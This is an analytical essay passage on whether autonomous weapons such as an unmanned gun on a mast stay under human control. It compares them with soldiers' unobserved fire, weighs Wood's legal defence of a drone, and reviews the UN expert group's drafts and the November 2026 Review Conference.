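The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report little except that the bombs hit. On missions against targets that turn up during a flight, pilots get only the information they need and may not know what type of target they are attacking.

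Article 36 has argued that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not substantive human control. The pilot's control is doubtful by that test. Ekelhof thinks asking about the pilot is probably a mistake, because the important decisions belong to the people who set the objectives, approved the target and estimated the harm. On this view, control is distributed among them, and the useful question is whether the military organisation as a whole has it.

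This case shows that human control does not require a person to see each target before an attack. Anyone who thinks it does has to condemn the F-16 mission and most long-range artillery fire along with the gun on the mast. The case also supports the defenders' claim that people can exercise control through choices they make well before the weapon fires.

### Whether anyone checked this target

Distributed control still requires someone to do each part of the job. In Ekelhof's case, planners had examined the particular compound and concluded that it was military, so the pilot did not need to check it again. At the tree line, no one has checked who is in the smoke. The gun's commander could not have checked that morning, when there may have been nobody there.

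| Question | F-16 at night | Patrol | Gun on the mast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this kind of target lawful? | Planners and lawyers | The general who wrote the rule | The officers who approved the target profile |
| Is this particular target of that kind? | Planners, before take-off | The patrol leader, from a glimpse | The software |
| Who else is nearby? | Analysts who estimated the harm | The patrol leader, as far as anyone can tell | The commander, when switching it on |
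| Who can still call it off? | The pilot, until release | The patrol leader, before each burst | A supervisor, if one is watching |

The F-16 pilot therefore fires at a target the pilot cannot verify, while the patrol fires at one that nobody has verified. The first premise of the argument covers both cases, but only the patrol resembles the gun. Even a long chain of people does not guarantee a good check. A pilot sent to bomb the school in Minab would have received precise coordinates and could have released the bombs just as confidently.

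The claim that states regard present practice as human control is true in a weak sense. In Vietnam, people chose the crossroads for harassment fire, loaded the guns and fired them. But the shells fell at irregular hours regardless of what was on the trail, so the practice was very poor at what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, which means responding to the facts that matter. A missile-defence gun on a ship in empty water responds to those facts better, although no one approves its individual shots.

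Harassment fire is under "human control" if the term means only that humans did it, but so is almost anything else a soldier does with a weapon. A stricter definition requires control good enough to justify the fire. States have often decided that their own soldiers lacked such control, as the restrictions on unobserved fire in Iraq and Afghanistan show. Anyone who defends automation by comparing it with present practice therefore has to choose which practice to use, because the worst of it sets a low standard.

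Someone who is sure that the gun lacks adequate control could also reverse the argument and conclude from its resemblance to the patrol that the patrol lacks it too. The resemblance alone gives no reason to prefer one conclusion to the other, since two similar systems may both lack adequate control.

### A drone that shoots cleaners

Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives the most developed legal defence. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, next to an office building. Five to ten civilians, including secretaries and cleaners, work in the command centre alongside the soldiers. The target is important enough that the attacker could lawfully cause up to 20 civilian deaths.

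The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms very reliably but is only moderately good at recognising weapons. It sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot between three and five civilians.

Wood argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks, and that the attacker is the human, not the drone. A machine cannot make choices and only executes a process, much as a shell follows its path. The human has directed both weapons at the command centre, so Wood rejects the objection that the drone aims at the cleaners while the bomb kills them incidentally. The bomb is even less able than the drone to tell a cleaner from a soldier. Since the law requires attackers to choose feasible means that reduce civilian harm, Wood concludes that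 using the bomb here would be illegal.

This argument is strong when the alternative is a bomb. A rule that made the attacker kill ten civilians to avoid having a machine misidentify four of them would be hard to defend to the six whom the machine would have spared. But the alternative may be a squad of soldiers. A soldier who meets someone holding a long object must ask whether that person is a fighter, and must hold fire if the doubt is too great. On Wood's account, the drone never has to meet that duty because it makes no decisions, and its owner has to assess only the building as a whole. An army could therefore replace 30 judgments about individual people with one judgment about the building, made before the drone enters.

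By the same reasoning, a six-hour deployment of the gun on the mast would count as one attack. The doubt rule would apply when the commander switched the gun on, before anyone had appeared whose status could be in doubt. Roff and Moyes insisted on individual attacks to avoid this result. Wood can answer that the owner must still take precautions and keep the expected harm proportionate, and that a weapon likely to shoot many farmers would fail those tests. Those requirements do limit the weapon's use, but they protect the farmers as a group without securing any individual farmer the benefit of the doubt.

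Wood also applies the Rendulic rule to wounded enemies. A soldier clearing a trench can see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but the pilot of a fast aircraft strafing the same trench cannot, and the law doesn't expect the pilot to. A weapon that makes it hard to recognise the wounded is not illegal for that reason alone. The same principle would excuse a gun with poor sensors, which is troubling if its owner could have bought better ones. Wood answers that commanders may use a very limited system only where the mission justifies the risk.

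Wood is more cautious about wars in which fighters dress like civilians than the argument from present practice requires. Wood accepts that a machine usually couldn't tell fighters from civilians while no one is fighting, but adds that soldiers can't either. In Wood's view, both should often hold fire until a person does something violent, and a cautious program would treat people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. Such a program would spare the shepherd with the phone, whom many soldiers would have shot for hostile intent. The machine Wood defends therefore follows a stricter rule than soldiers do. This makes the case for the machine stronger, but it is no longer a comparison of two shooters under the same rule.

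### What changes when a machine applies the rule

Even if the gun has the same rule and evidence as the patrol, the claim that humans control it as much as they control the patrol depends on several further assumptions.

One is that people can predict the gun as well as they can predict soldiers. A machine is more consistent, because it does the same thing each time it receives the same readings. But a commander also needs to foresee what it will do in this field. Most officers can guess that a frightened recruit may shoot at a speeding car, because they can imagine being frightened themselves. They couldn't guess from their own experience that a gun mistakes hoes for rifles. Wood sensibly proposes that a system should be "predictable enough for a particular mission". The attacker in the command centre meets this standard by knowing about the mops, but the commander at the tree line could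 meet it only with test results from similar fields.

The argument also assumes that how often the rule is applied before someone corrects it doesn't matter. In the earlier example, patrols fired 100 times a year and guns 1,000 times. Suppose the harvest begins, farmers start carrying long tools, and half of all shots hit the wrong person until headquarters notices a month later. In that month, the patrols would fire about eight times and hit four farmers, while the guns would fire about 83 times and hit 42. The gap could be wider in practice, because a patrol that walks up to the first body may discover the mistake at once, while the guns' owner will discover it only if someone goes to look.

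A soldier's power to hold fire at the last moment is easy to overrate when nobody can see anything. In the example of the fair shot at the tree line, there is a 60% chance that the figure is an attacker. Holding fire spares him if he is harmless but lets some attacks succeed if he is not. With the earlier numbers, hesitation saves lives on average only if the soldier is more than 2.4 times as likely to hesitate when the figure is harmless as when he is an attacker. In thick smoke, the soldier cannot tell which he is facing, so he is equally likely to hesitate in both cases, and his power to hold fire saves no lives on balance.

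The shepherd, by contrast, is in plain view, and a soldier can notice that he is laughing or ask the police officer alongside whether anyone knows him. That soldier may easily beat the 2.4. A last look also gives a person the chance to refuse the rule or to show mercy to someone who is plainly a fighter, and the calculation includes neither. How much control a machine removes therefore depends on how much the soldier it replaced could have learned in those seconds.

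Finally, the patrol's 38% threshold depended on the danger to the patrol. That reason doesn't apply when an army gives the same threshold to an unmanned gun, because there is no one at the gun to be harmed.

### The limits states have discussed

People can control a weapon through earlier choices, so their control depends heavily on which choices they have to make. The December 2025 draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) set out some of these choices. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for a human to assess the legal obligations. Those responsible also had to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it could undertake on its own. Campaigners noticed that the word "meaningful" was missing. UNODA,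 the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the group's September 2026 session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The ICRC has wanted stricter limits since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It suggests restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A farmhouse or a crossroads can become a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, which a sensor can rarely establish. These proposals would ban the gun on the mast, since it fires at people, but not a ship's missile defence. Commenting on the group's next draft in August 2026, the ICRC (2026) defended its prohibitions and said its definition of these weapons "must not be weakened or reduced in scope".

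The definition determines which weapons the limits would cover. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained his understanding of it on the last day of the September session. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a weapon sent against a specific group of targets chosen by the attackers, such as a particular enemy formation, from one that makes its own selection within a class of targets. On this reading, the gun would be covered, because "whoever is shooting" is a class. Wood's drone would probably be covered too, because it selects which people to attack in the building the attacker chose.

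American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the text at that session, according to a Washington Post investigation. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that one was a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) adds that the deletions included requirements for systems to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and for users to consider ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Neither account lists the limits on time, area and number among the deletions, but those limits may still have been removed or changed.

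Removing "predictable" and "reliable" is awkward for anyone who defends autonomous weapons by comparing them with soldiers or shells. Wood's defence applies only to systems reliable enough for their users to foresee the results, so without some such requirement, the comparison with an artillery shell loses its main support. A government may have other reasons to resist the words, such as fear that opponents would use them to ban any software with a random element.

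The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March. Their argument has some merit. A commander who sends a weapon with a crude target profile into a busy town may already be breaking the rules on distinction and precautions, and a fixed limit on area that makes sense in a town could be pointless in mid-ocean. The case for new rules is that "feasible" and "reasonable" are hard to apply in advance, when an engineer has to choose a number. Other states also want new rules because the existing ones place duties on people and states, which leaves disputed gaps when a machine selects the target.

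Turkey joined the consensus subject to conditions, which its delegate read into the record. According to the same United Nations transcript, Turkey holds that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understands the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Ekelhof's research supports the point about constant control. The self-protection remark is more worrying, because it could cover both a ship's gun that protects a crew and an unmanned gun that shoots people to prevent damage to itself.

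The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The Pentagon is also updating its 2023 directive, parts of which resembled several of the deleted UN provisions. The update was due in early September, but 谭 reports that the government had not published a new version by late September. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The United States may accept standards in its own orders that it won't accept in a treaty, as it long did with the presumption of civilian status. The deletions could also indicate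 what the new directive will leave out.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The countries that belong to the weapons convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

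*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegations weakened a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on AI weapons by 2028, which a clear majority had backed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

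ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen positively or negatively. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text during the week, but attributes the last-night refusals to Russia.

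No new treaty currently limits how large an area an autonomous weapon may cover, how long it may operate or how many attacks it may make. The existing law of armed conflict still applies, as do each government's orders to its own forces.

### Which limits would also restrict soldiers

If the worry about the gun is that it fires at targets nobody has verified, the same limits should often apply to soldiers who do that. At present they mostly don't. The Department of Defense directive excludes unguided munitions and mines, so its requirements on testing and human judgment don't cover a battery that shells a crossroads all night. The Geneva proposals likewise concern only autonomous weapons. Ordinary shells are treated differently because they don't search for anything after they leave the barrel, but that difference matters little to civilians on the road.

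| Proposed limit | Effect on the gun | Effect on soldiers' unobserved fire, if it applied to them |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | It could not fire at people in the trees | No more shelling of crossroads or suspected ambush sites |
| A short duration | It switches off after a few hours | Permission to fire into an "empty" valley expires |
| A small area | It can fire only into this tree line | No free-fire zone covering a whole district |
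| Few engagements | It stops after three bursts and asks | One shell, then a check before the next |
| Human review of each target | Someone must approve the warm shape | Little change, since officers already approve the map reference |
| No targeting of people | An army could not use it here | No suppressing fire at riflemen |

A limit on duration transfers particularly well, because the information behind both kinds of fire goes out of date. If permission to fire into an "empty" valley lapsed every few days, someone would have to look again before renewing it. States have already accepted such a limit for some mines, which follow a very simple firing rule with no one present. The convention's amended protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to be designed so that at least 90% destroy themselves within 30 days.

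A limit of one shell per target until somebody reported the effect would have stopped gunners in Vietnam from shelling unconfirmed targets all night. The African Union force in Somalia imposed almost exactly that rule on its rocket crews. Such a limit has to cap the shots per human decision, though. If it capped only the total for the night, staff officers could still use up the allowance on places where nobody had seen an enemy.

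Modest area limits already exist. Additional Protocol I forbids bombardments that treat several clearly separated military objectives in a town as one. A free-fire zone in open country may fall outside that rule, but the ban on attacking civilians still applies there.

Requiring a human to review each target, which seems the strongest safeguard on the list, was one of those that the United States and Russia removed. It would make a large difference to a weapon that now selects targets alone, but it can do little without a standard for the information the reviewer must have. In unobserved human fire, officers reviewed every crossroads they shelled but lacked evidence that an enemy was there.

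The ban on targeting people is different, because no army would accept it for its soldiers. A patrol that may not fire at a rifleman in the smoke cannot defend itself. The patrol is as uncertain about its target as a machine would be, so anyone who supports the ban only for machines needs a reason other than uncertainty. One reason is that a machine usually has no life to defend, which justifies a much higher threshold for firing but not a complete ban. Another is that a person should decide on each killing, even when the machine would make fewer mistakes. The comparison with soldiers doesn't count against the second reason, because a person in the patrol makes the decision, even when he can see very little.

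Armies can adopt the other limits now, without waiting for diplomats. A commander could require every permission for unobserved fire, whether by a crew or a machine, to specify a place, an expiry time and a maximum number of shots.
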